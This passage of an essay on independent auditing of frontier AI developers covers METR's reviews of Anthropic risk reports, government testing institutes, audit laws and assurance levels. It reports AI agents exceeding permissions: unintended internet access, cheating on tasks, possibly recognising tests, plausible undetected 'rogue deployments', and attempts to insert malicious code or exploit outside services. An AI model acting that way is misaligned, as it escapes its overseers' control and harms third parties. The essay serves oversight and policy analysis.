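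Colleagues can also overlook the same things. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

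### Three outside reviews

METR (2025), a non-profit group that tests frontier models, wrote the outside review of Anthropic's pilot report. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and the team finished its review about three weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and asked more than two dozen questions. The team found the redactions reasonable but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage.

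METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised some of those tests as artificial. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of 10 per cent.

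Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The revisions improved Anthropic's argument but came too late to affect the release, since people had already been using the model for weeks. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that record of use.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did not use its veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model had changed. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

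From 6 March to 27 April, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so Anthropic would have got the most reassuring result possible even if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent.

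Five people gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had reviewed the report internally, but the miscount remained in late April. METR learned of it from Anthropic's private replies, so a reviewer with only the published report could not have caught it.

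METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. Anthropic again had a veto, and this time METR published without any redactions.

METR's third review covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, for the period from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to detect and shut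 down.

The companies could not veto this report, but they could redact their own information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also leave the exercise silently, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

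Outside researchers have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In all this work, reviewers found weaknesses but had to rely on persuasion to get anything changed.

### Government institutes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI has far fewer resources. Both test some models before release, and the UK government says companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

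British testing is voluntary. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute was receiving early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he did not rule out legislation. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

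The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January Narayan had declined to tell an MP which companies' models the institute had tested, saying that the government does not give "a running commentary". That policy may encourage companies to cooperate, but it also usually lets them refuse without embarrassment.

The US government can be much more forceful. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions that essentially stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access to get the restrictions lifted. This authority belongs to the government as a whole rather than to CAISI's testers, and an export ban is a crude way to correct a badly designed survey.

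### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. Brundage and colleagues note that this applies only if the company can find qualified evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A company could give evaluators a few days with its public chatbot and argue that this was appropriate.

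Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require them. The Illinois law's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these companies must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028.

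Auditing compliance is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. England's education department followed its process throughout and still left Cumbria's pupils out of its figures. A developer could likewise follow its safety framework perfectly and miss a danger that the framework does not cover.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may check AI developers' work. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit a company's controls for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Developers covered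 by the Illinois law may need an auditor a year before California's register is due.

### Levels of assurance

A company can call a review an "independent audit" whether the auditors spent three weeks with a chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make the difference clear:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
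|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model and some internal documents | Undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, company records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
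| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 3 is currently very difficult, and level 4 is not yet feasible. They count METR's review of the 2025 pilot report among the first level 1 audits. Some of them work for METR and other organisations that might carry out future audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

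The higher levels cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines one model can overlook a riskier one. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. An evaluator who tested only models awaiting release would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, as the EU's Model Reports should. They want the audit to lapse if those conditions change, even if it is recent.

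### Obstacles to outside review

Few people can do this work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They suggest accrediting more auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security. Money is probably less of a problem for large developers, since a $1 million audit would cost a company with revenue of $500 million only 0.2 per cent of it. Governments have the same shortage. UK departments told the National Audit Office that they lacked staff with the skills to check even their own models.

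A reviewer may also go easy on a company that pays it. Financial auditors commonly use a benchmark of 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees to judge whether it depends too heavily on one client. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. Insurers, a regulator or an industry levy could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work. The evaluator would also still need future access, whoever paid. Government assurers have a similar conflict when they work for the department whose model they are checking, often alongside the people who built it.

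Companies worry that reviewers will leak their secrets or let someone steal a model. Reviewers can reduce these risks by working at the company's offices or on computers that it monitors. A taskforce convened by RUSI (2026), a defence and security think tank, produced a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. In trials with Anthropic and the UK institute, software let evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

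Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. eWeek reports that a misconfigured test at the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another organisation's service. Public and private testers therefore need better containment before they receive more capable models with fewer safeguards.

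Evaluators often have only days to test a model before its release, and rarely more than a few weeks. The company may change the model during that time, which can make earlier results useless. The UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap ones may understate a model's hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some commissioners also leave government assurers too little time.

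One answer is to review companies on a regular schedule instead of before each launch, as METR did with the four developers. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as who may delay a release, once or twice a year. That would leave more time before a launch to test what is new. A regular review can't replace testing before release, though, because it may come after a dangerous model is already in use.

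### Which government arrangement fits best

Developers could rely on a separate internal team, as UK departments do. Such a team can work quickly and see almost everything, and every developer probably needs one. But outsiders could not tell when managers had overruled it.

A public audit office would be more independent. The National Audit Office does not work for the departments it examines, and it found that records were missing, which the departments' own reports had not revealed. But its study came almost nine years after the Macpherson review. A similar delay would be too long for frontier AI, because a developer may replace its best model several times a year.

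The best fit is a supervisor that examines the developer's own validation, as bank supervisors do. The developer would still do most of the testing, so the supervisor would not need as large a laboratory. The Federal Reserve describes a similar division of work within banks, where internal auditors generally assess whether validation is rigorous instead of repeating it.

If a developer runs 400 safety tests and 40 are seriously flawed, an examiner who thoroughly checks 20 at random has nearly a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed test. The examiner could then order the developer to recheck the rest. Sampling can't reveal a danger that the developer never tested for, so the supervisor would also have to commission some tests of its own.

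Outside evaluators could do much of that work. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and speed. If the supervisor chose the auditor and received the full report, the company could not pick a lenient auditor or quietly end a critical review.

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing example, now that the Commission can enforce its rules. But it may have too few staff, and legal powers achieve little if officials are reluctant to use them. Still, outside reviewers lack these powers. METR could only recommend that Anthropic use a larger sample and better questions in future surveys, while a supervisor with the same findings could have made Anthropic repeat the survey before relying on it.
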